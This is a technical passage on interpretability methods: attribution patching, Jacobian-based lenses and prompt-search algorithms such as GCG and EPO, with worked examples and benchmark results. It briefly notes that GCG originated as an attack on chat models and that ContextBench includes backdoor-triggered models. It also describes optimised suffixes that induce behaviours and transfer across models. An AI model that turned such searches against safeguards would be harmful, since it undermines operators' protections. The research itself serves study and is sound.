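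The gradient covers both routes. For a component at the scored position, it is

g_c = v + r_c,

where v arrives along the residual stream and r_c is everything that passes through later components. A small change Δ in the component's output therefore changes the score by about Δ·v directly and Δ·r_c indirectly. At earlier positions only r_c remains. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, make the same distinction for SAE latents, adding the effects that pass through later modules to the latent's direct effect on the output.

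### Attribution patching

The most reliable way to measure a component's effect is to change its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that involves the concept and a corrupted prompt of the same length that doesn't. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, replacing one component's output at one position with its value from the clean run, and records how much the score changes. Each component at each position needs its own run. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP, has 1,056 components, so a 20-token prompt needs 21,120 runs.

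Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is a component's output, the first-order Taylor expansion of the score around the corrupted run gives

s(a_clean) − s(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇s,

with the gradient taken at a_corrupted. In the code below, `outs` holds the gradient-connected sublayer outputs from the corrupted run, up to the readout layer, and `clean` holds detached outputs from the clean run.

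```python
grads = torch.autograd.grad(score, list(outs.values()))

total, direct = {}, {}
for (name, a), g in zip(outs.items(), grads):
    diff = clean[name] - a.detach()          # 1, tokens, d
    total[name] = (diff * g).sum(-1)         # one number per token
    direct[name] = diff[:, -1] @ v           # scored position only
```

As a small example, suppose v = (1, 0) and the residual stream in the corrupted run is (1, 1) just before the last MLP. Given a stream (x, y), this MLP adds ReLU(2y − 1) to the first coordinate. Here it adds 1, so the score is 2. The gradient of the score with respect to anything written before the MLP is (1, 2), the sum of a direct part (1, 0) and an indirect part (0, 2). The table gives the results for three heads that write to the stream before the MLP.

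| Head | Clean minus corrupted | Direct effect | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| C | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For head A the estimate is exact, and more than half of the effect goes through the MLP. Head B writes a little of the concept directly, but it mainly reduces what the MLP adds. The estimate for head B is too large because the ReLU switches off partway through the change, while the gradient is calculated as if it stayed on.

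### Where the linear estimate fails

Saturated attention causes larger errors. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 8, which gives it 99.97% of the weight. In the clean run the second token's score is higher by 8, so patching moves almost all the weight to the second token. But the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, is nearly flat here, with a slope of 0.0003. The linear estimate for a change of 16 is therefore a shift of 0.005 instead of 0.999, which makes the head look irrelevant even if it determines the model's output.

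Normalisation can hide an effect in a similar way. If a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (1, 3), dividing by the length makes the first coordinate fall from 1 to 0.32. But at the starting point, the derivative of the normalised first coordinate with respect to the second coordinate is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Head C writes 0.5 of the concept, which causes the MLP to add 0.5 less, so the two paths cancel. The total of zero is correct, but ranking components by their totals would miss that this head writes the concept. In a real model, large paths usually cancel only approximately, so a small error in either one can change the sign of the estimated total.

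In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed AtP*, a version of attribution patching that better handles attention and cancellation. It estimates the effect of a head's queries and keys by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this gives the correct shift of 0.999. AtP* exposes cancellation by repeating the backward pass with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the gradient through the MLP gives head C an estimate of 0.5, so the head stays in the ranking. In the team's comparison of fast substitutes for activation patching, ordinary attribution patching beat the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it.

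Integrated gradients account for the curvature by averaging the gradients at points on the straight line from the corrupted to the clean activation, instead of using only the gradient at the corrupted activation. With infinitely many points, the average gradient times the difference between the two activations equals the true effect. For head B, the ReLU is on for the first 62.5% of the line, so the average gradient is (1, 1.25) and the estimate is exactly −0.9. Ten evenly spaced points give −0.86, which reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.04. The method also handles the saturated softmax if some of the points fall where the softmax is steep. It takes a lot of compute because each component has its own line, and ten points require ten forward and backward passes per component. Faster versions move the input embeddings or a whole layer along a single line and compute the gradients for all components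 together, but the estimate for each component is no longer exact.

### Jacobians that reproduce the output

Even an accurate gradient measures how the score responds to changes, not how the current score was produced. For example, a normalisation step that divides h = (3, 4) by its length, 5, outputs (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the step's Jacobian by h gives zero, because lengthening h doesn't change the output. If the code detaches the length, treating it as the constant 5, the Jacobian becomes one fifth of the identity matrix, and multiplying it by h gives the actual output, (0.6, 0.8).

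Work on equivalent linear mappings applies this idea to a whole model by detaching the attention weights and the gates that scale the MLP's units, as well as the lengths in the normalisation steps. Each head's output is then a fixed weighted sum, and in a model without bias terms, every remaining operation is linear. Multiplying the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the input embeddings by those embeddings therefore reproduces the final activation exactly. This makes the activation's projection onto v exactly the sum of one contribution per input token.

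The split is exact only for the prompt that produced the detached values. It also gives a token no credit for directing attention or opening a gate, because the mapping holds both fixed. If the word "not" matters only because it changes where a head attends, its contribution through that head can be zero, even though activation patching would find the effect.

### Reading gradients as words

The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. The same can be done with a gradient with respect to an activation, since it has as many coordinates as the activation. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the backward pass of an ordinary output loss. Ignoring normalisation, the gradient at the top of the model is a weighted sum of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors. Each token's weight is its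 predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the target token. If a three-token vocabulary has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second token is the target, the weights are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. A step against the gradient therefore adds a multiple of the target's vector and subtracts multiples of the others.

Katz and colleagues also show why the much larger gradients of weight matrices are readable. For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient of an MLP matrix is the sum of n outer products, each of an input vector and a backward-pass vector, so one can read n pairs of vectors instead of thousands of rows. In an update that teaches a model to answer "Paris" to "Lionel Messi plays for", the gradient of the MLP's first matrix contains copies of the inputs, which the logit lens decodes as "team". The gradient of the second matrix shifts the MLP's output towards the new answer.

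With an internal objective, the backward pass starts from v instead of this weighted sum. The decoded gradient then suggests which words an earlier sublayer would have to write to raise the projection. Decoding is least reliable in early layers, because the unembedding matrix fits the final layer's coordinates and the model may represent the same words differently in earlier layers.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

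Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this change of coordinates with an averaged Jacobian. For each layer ℓ of Anthropic's Claude models they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

the average effect of the activation at position t on the final activation at the same position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, normalises the result and applies the unembedding, which gives a ranked list of tokens. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

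The matrix also gives one direction per token. If u is the unembedding vector for "spider", the J-lens vector for "spider" at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀu. This is the gradient of the final activation's projection onto u, averaged over contexts, so the J-lens averages the same gradient that attribution patching uses for individual contexts. Computing a single direction takes only one backward pass per sequence, without the full matrix.

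The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has coordinates, so the J-lens vectors usually span the whole activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variance. They argue that the J-space still works like the global workspace in a theory of human consciousness, a small store of information that many processes can read. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

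Swapping one J-lens vector for another tests whether the model uses these vectors. If the columns of a matrix V are two J-lens vectors, an activation h has coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap exchanges the two coordinates to give c′ and replaces h with h + V(c′ − c), which leaves the component of h orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the vectors for "spider" and "ant" at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the substituted concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

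Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the first swap changes the answer because the model uses the concept to work it out, not because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

Another experiment used difference-of-means directions for the unspoken concepts, computed without the J-lens. The J-space part of each direction explained only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. To test whether the rest also acted through the J-space, the team repeated the second swap while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. The success rate fell to 6%, so most of the second swap's effect had passed through the J-space.

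The J-space doesn't mediate everything the model does. When the model was given a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in both cases, so a concept can be readable at a position without affecting what the model does there.

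*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and predicts that the J-lens will be useful but limited in practice. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result on a much smaller, older model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, with the average computed over 30 and then 150 sequences. Using too few sequences probably doesn't explain this, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. They also found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, so that part of the GPT-2 result doesn't contradict theirs. However, the J-lens also did worse on the test where the post's author had expected it to do better.

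In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the J-lens fails there or there is nothing to read. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) show in *R-lens* that the backward pass causes at least part of the problem. They detach the denominator in the residual stream's normalisation steps and the nonlinear factor in each MLP gate, much as in an equivalent linear mapping, but leave attention unchanged. They also halve the gradient to each factor in the product of a gate and its input. For the product 2 × 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 12, so halving the gradients restores the correct total of 6.

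With these changes, the R-lens read "Japan" from the token "sushi" at layer 2 in a question about the capital of sushi's country of origin, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction on nearly all models, though the test used only 30 questions. On the smallest models, the R-lens readouts were no better than those of the J-lens. The changed backward pass no longer computes the model's true derivative, so the evidence for the R-lens is the larger drop in accuracy when its directions are removed.

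### Concepts of more than one token

A J-lens vector exists only for a single token, so the lens can show "black" but not "black hole". Averaging the vectors for the two words would lose their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents a method called Concept Lens, which uses the top-ranked tokens as first words and lets the model complete each into a candidate concept. It then prompts the model to remember the candidate while reading "The capital of France is Paris". The activations on that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the whole phrase. To transfer this direction to another layer, the method finds the direction there whose J-lens effect is closest to the original's, with a penalty on its length.

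Gong and colleagues checked these directions against a known answer by splitting single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Among 500 words, the derived direction was closest to the J-lens vector of the correct word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for directions built from the fragments alone.

They also tested the full method on five models with 2,400 sentences that hint at an unnamed concept. It ranked the concept in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of sentences with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that needs a predefined list of concepts. Adding the right concept to the list of candidates raised the success rate to 80–99%, so most of the failures came from the search for candidates. Swapping the derived directions also moved the models' answers towards those for the replacement concept. A researcher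 who wants to trace a phrase can therefore obtain a candidate v without first collecting examples of the phrase, although the method still needs some calibration for each model.

### How the best direction changes with the context

Averaging Jacobians assumes that a direction has a similar effect in different contexts. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured a concept by the total probability of tokens that express it, and calculated how much this probability changes when an activation moves a small distance along v:

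change ≈ σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv).

Here J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output logits in one context, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability p. The first factor, capacity, is the size of the direction's effect on the whole output. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the concept's current probability q and equals √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but only 0.03 when q is 0.001. The third, alignment, is how much the change in logits favours the concept's tokens over others.

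In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", capacity at the last token is more than three times that at earlier tokens. But the alignment of a fixed "green" direction is only 0.14 at the last token, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green" therefore has 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the predicted probability of "green" as adding it at the last token, even though "green" is seven tokens earlier. Across 16,000 web texts, adding a fixed difference-of-means direction had an 84% smaller effect when capacity was low and a 95% smaller effect when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the direction could suppress its own concept.

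Shafran and Geva then calculated the direction that best promotes each concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. Because different directions can still have the same effect, Shafran and Geva also tested the best direction from one context in another. In early layers, the transferred direction achieved less than a tenth of the alignment of the new context's own best direction, and in later layers it achieved at most 40%.

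These results show that a fixed vector is limited in early layers, which may be one reason J-lens readouts are poor there. They are consistent with successful swaps in the middle layers, where a shared direction can change the answer even when it is well below the local optimum.

Attribution patching is less prone to this problem because it recalculates the gradient for every prompt. Only v at the readout layer stays fixed, and the gradient gives the corresponding direction at each earlier layer in each context. Projecting earlier activations onto v itself ignores these changes in direction, so it can miss an early component that is essential to the concept but whose output has no projection onto v. Averaging the gradients over prompts before multiplying by the activation differences also ignores how the gradient varies between prompts, so it is safer to compute the effects for each prompt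 before averaging.

Even a correct trace explains only the projection. Shafran and Geva found that increasing the projection can leave the concept's expression unchanged or reduce it. They measured concepts by output tokens, so their results don't show that the projection itself means something different in each context. A researcher can check whether the traced components affect expression by actually patching the highest-ranked ones and recording both the projection and the probability of the concept's tokens. If only the projection rises, the trace has found components that write v, but not the ones that make the model express the concept.

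## Searching for text that activates a chosen direction

Tracing a concept direction shows which parts of a model contribute to it for a given text. To find the text that activates the direction most strongly, a researcher can search for prompt tokens that increase an internal objective, such as the projection of the model's activations onto the direction.

The usual alternative is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest activations. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that a single scan can serve thousands of directions at once, but takes a lot of computation if only one is of interest. A scan also finds only what the text contains. For example, if a topic and a language always occur together in the text, the scan can't show which one activates the direction, whereas a search can try each separately.

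### Ranking replacement tokens

Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. A search can optimise continuous embeddings instead, but replacing each one with the nearest token embedding afterwards can undo most of the gain.

The standard solution uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. One writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix E picks out the token's row, so the embedding lookup becomes an operation that autograd can differentiate. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at one position, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is Eg, which has one entry per vocabulary item. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is then

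s(b) − s(a) ≈ (E_b − E_a) · g.

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. With the hook from the earlier PyTorch example in place, the code is:

```python
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight            # vocabulary, d
onehot = torch.nn.functional.one_hot(ids, E.shape[0]).to(E.dtype)
onehot.requires_grad_(True)
model(inputs_embeds=onehot @ E)

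score = acts["resid"][0, -1] @ v
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(score, onehot)         # 1, tokens, vocabulary
gain = grad - grad.gather(-1, ids.unsqueeze(-1))   # estimated gains
best = gain.topk(512, dim=-1).indices              # shortlist per position
```

The gradient gives a linear estimate of how replacing a token changes the score, and this estimate can be wrong because a replacement is rarely a small change. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the score is 0.5x + 2y − y², and the current token is at (1, 0), where the gradient is (0.5, 2). For a token at (1.2, 0.3), the estimated gain is 0.7 and the true gain is 0.61. For a more distant token at (−2, 2), the estimated gain is 2.5, but the score falls by 1.5. The estimate ranks the worse token first, so a program has to run the model on each candidate before accepting it.

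Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for attacking chat models, repeats three steps:

1. Run a backward pass and shortlist the k best-ranked tokens at each position.
2. Create a batch of candidate prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
3. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the best score.

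Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks token replacements when the objective is an SAE latent's activation. For 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B, they drew replacements from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens at points along earlier GCG runs. Among these tokens, a better rank hardly made a replacement more likely to raise the activation, though the largest increases tended to come from the top ranks. Sampling replacements from the model's next-token predictions also produced many improvements, including some that the gradient had ranked near the bottom.

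GCG accepts only the best single replacement at each step, so it can stop at a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though a much better prompt exists. On a set of mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues found that runs from the same starting prompt typically differed in their final activation by 20% of the highest activation in dataset text. A low final activation may therefore mean only that the search got stuck.

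*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimises a one-token label for a feature, which a language model uses to predict where in a text the feature will be active. The label is represented as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Because the probabilities can change by small amounts, the method can use ordinary gradient descent instead of discrete token replacements. In one run, the probability concentrated on "animal" after several hundred steps. The distribution must end up on a single token to avoid the problem of converting an arbitrary vector back into text.

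### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for improbable text and called their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t with n tokens, it maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t), where CE(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)).

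f is the internal objective and CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when a language model assigns each token a high probability given the ones before it. The weight λ controls the tradeoff between activation and fluency. In the Pile, a large collection of English text, 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A cross-entropy of 3.7 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 40 per token. A cross-entropy of 6, about two standard deviations above the average, corresponds to 1 in 400.

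Two prompts that EPO found for the same neuron show the trade-off between activation and cross-entropy. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled prompt ending in "example," has a higher activation, 10.16, but also a higher cross-entropy, 8.16. The garbled prompt has the higher objective when λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), but the readable one does when λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00).

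The best λ depends on the feature, so EPO searches with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once, keeping one prompt for each. At each step, it generates 32 variants of every prompt, as GCG does, and runs the model on all 256. For each λ it then keeps the variant with the highest L_λ, whichever prompt that variant came from. EPO may keep the same variant for several values of λ, which worked much better than requiring eight different variants. The final prompts range from fluent and moderately activating to garbled and strongly activating, and the researcher chooses among them.

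EPO also restarts every 30 steps to avoid getting stuck. It draws a λ at random, keeps only the best prompt for that value and rebuilds the population from it. Results get worse at first, but within ten steps they are usually better than before at every level of fluency. A full 300-step run takes 76,800 forward passes on candidates, or about 200 seconds on one graphics card for short prompts.

### Searched prompts compared with dataset text

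Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". They found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher would otherwise have to scan a great deal of text to discover. Combinations such as "ie for example" activate it even more strongly, perhaps because the effects of several phrases add up. In 60 runs with different random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so some runs still got stuck despite restarts.

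This neuron's activation indicates the concept only above a certain level. Nearly all prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO also found prompts that exceeded the highest activation in dataset text, 4.6, but the prompts with the highest activations had no recognisable theme, so they did not show that the neuron represents any one concept. They contained words such as "nodal" and "modules", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending".

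To test how far text can move the residual stream, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared the highest projection from EPO with the highest from 1,024 random prompts and from 100 million tokens of the Pile. They first standardised each coordinate of the activation so that coordinates with large values did not dominate. EPO reached the highest projections when there was no limit on how improbable its prompts could be. When the team counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile did slightly better, though the two distributions were similar.

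For the "example" neuron, by contrast, the best searched prompts at a cross-entropy of about 4 had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The comparison favoured EPO because it pooled 60 runs on one neuron, but it shows that fluent text found by search can exceed a dataset's strongest activations when a feature responds to a definite pattern. A random direction probably mixes many features in proportions that no fluent sentence matches.

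### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced a benchmark of 715 tasks for this kind of search. In 205 tasks, the aim is to write fluent text that activates a given SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. The latents vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Another 500 tasks require writing a new sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different word at the end. The remaining ten use models that developers trained to respond to hidden triggers.

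EPO changes one token at a time, which makes some improvements hard to reach. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone produces nonsense, so the search may never try the pair. Graham and colleagues added larger changes in two ways:

- **EPO-Assist** passes the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and adds its more natural variations to the population. GPT-4o receives no description of the latent.
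- **EPO-Inpainting** keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 steps, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, rewrites the rest.

The methods were tested on 102 Gemma latents, and only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. The table gives activations relative to that of the strongest passage in a training corpus, which is set to 1. The corpus row is below 1 because it averages several passages for each latent.

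| Method | Mean activation | Latents with valid text | Beats corpus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 69% |
| Corpus text | 0.85 | 99 | – |
| GPT-4o, given examples and a description | 0.45 | 75 | 17% |

Some latents had ratios above 20, which raise the means, so the win rates are more reliable. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 57%, but the confidence interval is 47% to 66%, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

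Here, unlike in the finding on random directions, optimized text still activates the target more than dataset text does under a fluency limit, perhaps because the limit is much looser. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 8,000 per token, which allows text that few readers would call fluent. The targets also differ, since training makes SAE latents, unlike random directions, respond to specific patterns.

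The story tasks show how a search can increase its objective in an unintended way. The objective is the difference between the model's logits for two possible final words. In one story, Max packs for a hike and reaches the summit, and the target is "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO produced a sensible sentence, "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". In another, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the target is "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This sentence makes "rash" more likely by evoking the skin condition, although the word should mean "hasty" in the story.

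Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist did so in two. EPO used another sense of a word once, and GCG did so twice. Rejecting any candidate that contains the target word would prevent the most common shortcut, but a filter for unintended meanings is much harder to write.

What counts as a shortcut is less clear for an SAE latent, because the researcher often doesn't know exactly what the latent responds to. For one latent in the benchmark, Neuronpedia, a public database of such latents, had a misleading automatically generated description. GPT-4o followed the description and failed to activate the latent, whereas the EPO methods found that it responds mainly to the number "1". Judged by the description, this result would look like a shortcut, but it showed that the description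 was misleading.

### Does fluency make the prompts more informative?

Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether a fluency penalty is necessary. When they reran GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents, stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters then judged how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the pattern each latent detects. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Without a penalty, prompts with higher activations were usually clearer (correlation 0.65), and nearly all prompts that exceeded the dataset's highest activation were easy to interpret.

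This is the best evidence here that a higher score can mean the text has more of the concept, though it applies only to SAE latents in one small model. One of the raters was an author of the paper, and the raters saw explanations the authors had written. Some targets, such as the layer 3 neuron in Pythia, show no clear pattern even at high activation.

ADAPT first builds prompts by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the highest-scoring prompts. It then replaces tokens, alternating between candidates from the gradient and candidates from the model's predictions. It keeps separate groups of prompts so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others. Across 486 latents, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of them and a higher activation than EPO for 79%.

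In the same test, GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents, the opposite of the ContextBench result. GCG's score was the best of six independent prompts, while EPO's population tends to converge on variants of a single prompt. Cardoso and colleagues also compared activations without considering fluency, which favors GCG. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the search budget and on whether the comparison accepts garbled text.

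### Matching instead of maximising

Maximising a projection favours text that moves the activation far along v, regardless of how the text changes the activation in other directions. A researcher can instead choose a target activation h + αv, where h is the activation without the added text, and minimise the squared distance to it. If the text changes the activation by Δ, the squared distance is ‖Δ − αv‖², which is zero only when Δ = αv. For example, suppose that v = (1, 0) and α = 2, and that one text changes the activation by (6, 5) and another changes it by (1.8, 0.5). Maximising the projection selects the first text, because the projections are 6 and 1.8. Minimising the squared distance selects the second, because the squared distances are 41 and 0.29.

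*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, uses matching to look for text with the same effect as a steering vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. Akar calculated the vector separately at four layers, as the difference between the mean activations on German and English versions of the same questions and answers.

The search adds 20 tokens, a suffix, to the end of the user's question. Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the question and the answer, and these served as the positions to match. Akar ran the question without a suffix, added 2 times the steering vector to the activations at the marker tokens and recorded the results as the target t. If a is the activation at the same layer and position when the suffix s follows the question x, the loss is

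L(s) = Σ_layers Σ_positions ‖a(x, s) − t‖².

GCG then lowered this loss for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. A language-detection program checked whether the resulting answers were in German, and answers that only repeated a phrase counted as failures. The table shows the results for 30 questions on Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| Suffix that makes a fixed German opening likely | 36.7% |
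| Suffix with a target cosine, at one token | 40.0% |
| Suffix with a target cosine, at all marker tokens | 53.3% |
| Suffix with the squared-distance loss | 86.7% |
| Steering vector itself, at the marker tokens | 90.0% |

The suffix and the steering vector differ by only one answer out of 30. The squared distance may work better than the cosine because it constrains the whole activation, not only an angle. The comparison with the fixed opening is less conclusive because Akar tried only one opening, "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). On Qwen3 1.7B, the fixed-opening objective reached 83.3% and matching reached 96.7%. Matching also reached 96.7% on Qwen3 4B and 100% on Llama 3.2 3B.

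Answering in German is a convenient test because a user can ask for it, so text that produces the behaviour certainly exists. Success on this test doesn't show that text can reproduce every steering vector. Starting the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's gave no advantage on any of the four models.

### Transfer to new questions and other models

Each suffix so far was optimised for a single question. Akar also optimised one suffix jointly on 20 questions, then tested it on 30 new ones and on related models. The last column uses the original 20 questions.

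| Model used for the search | Its 20 questions | 30 new questions | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 73.3% | Gemma 1.1 2B: 65%; Gemma 2 9B: 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 95%; Qwen3 4B: 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 96.7% | Llama 3.2 1B: 95% |

The suffixes transferred better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. Transfer improved greatly when another model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the Gemma suffix worked for 96.7% of the new questions on the original model and for all of them on Gemma 2 9B. Readable text probably transfers better because it relies on meanings that the models share, whereas an unreadable suffix can depend on quirks of one model.

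The rewritten suffix was more successful than the unreadable one but not noticeably closer to the target, so the loss misses something that affects whether a suffix works on new questions. Rewriting only at the end was less reliable. On Gemma 2 2B, its success rate was 70% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and zero with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Soft suffixes as an upper bound

To measure how much the restriction to real tokens raises the loss, Akar replaced the suffix with a soft suffix, 20 vectors in embedding space that don't have to match any token. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust these vectors in small steps, and they reached lower losses than any suffix made of real tokens.

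With a steering strength of 1, soft suffixes produced German answers to 96.7% of questions on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 53.3% for suffixes made of real tokens. The target activations could therefore produce German, but the search over tokens fell short. Some of the 43-point gap could be noise. Repeating the token search at higher numerical precision gave 70%, and Akar considers the difference between 53.3% and 70% to be within the usual variation between runs.

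A soft suffix gives an upper bound on how well text can match the target, but not on how often the model shows the behaviour. At a strength of 2 on Qwen3 1.7B, soft suffixes succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 96.7% for real tokens. Many failures were empty answers, and Akar suspects that the vector was so strong that matching it closely pushed the activations to values the model couldn't use.

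Replacing each soft vector with the nearest real token produced no German answers. Soft suffixes can therefore show whether a target is reachable from the input embeddings, but finding an actual prompt requires a search over tokens.

### How far prompts and steering vectors are equivalent

Akar also turned suffixes back into steering vectors by subtracting the activations without the suffix from those with it. Adding the average of these differences over 30 questions, at a strength of 2, produced German 80% of the time. Using each question's own difference produced German only 63.3% of the time, perhaps because it contained changes specific to that question that averaging cancels. A suffix can also have effects that this vector doesn't capture, because the answer's tokens can attend to the suffix directly.

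Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain why a vector can replace part of a prompt. If an attention head gives an existing token an unnormalised weight of 1 and an added prompt token a weight of 3, a single token of weight 4 can replace both without changing the head's output, provided its value vector is one quarter of the first token's plus three quarters of the second's. Averaging the two tokens' activations in these proportions gives that value vector. If some direction affects the attention weight but not the value vector, moving the averaged activation along it gives the required weight. The match is exact for one head at one layer and one reading token, and the error can grow as the reading token's activation changes. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the match holds for a whole model.

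Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the probability of any prompt exactly reproducing a steered activation, meaning one changed by adding a vector, is zero. The basic reason is that a limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many points in a continuous space, and the steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them.

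A difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights as the activations, so it is not random and needs a further argument. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero under random initialisation. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. An earlier result that training preserves the relevant property extends the conclusion to trained models. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

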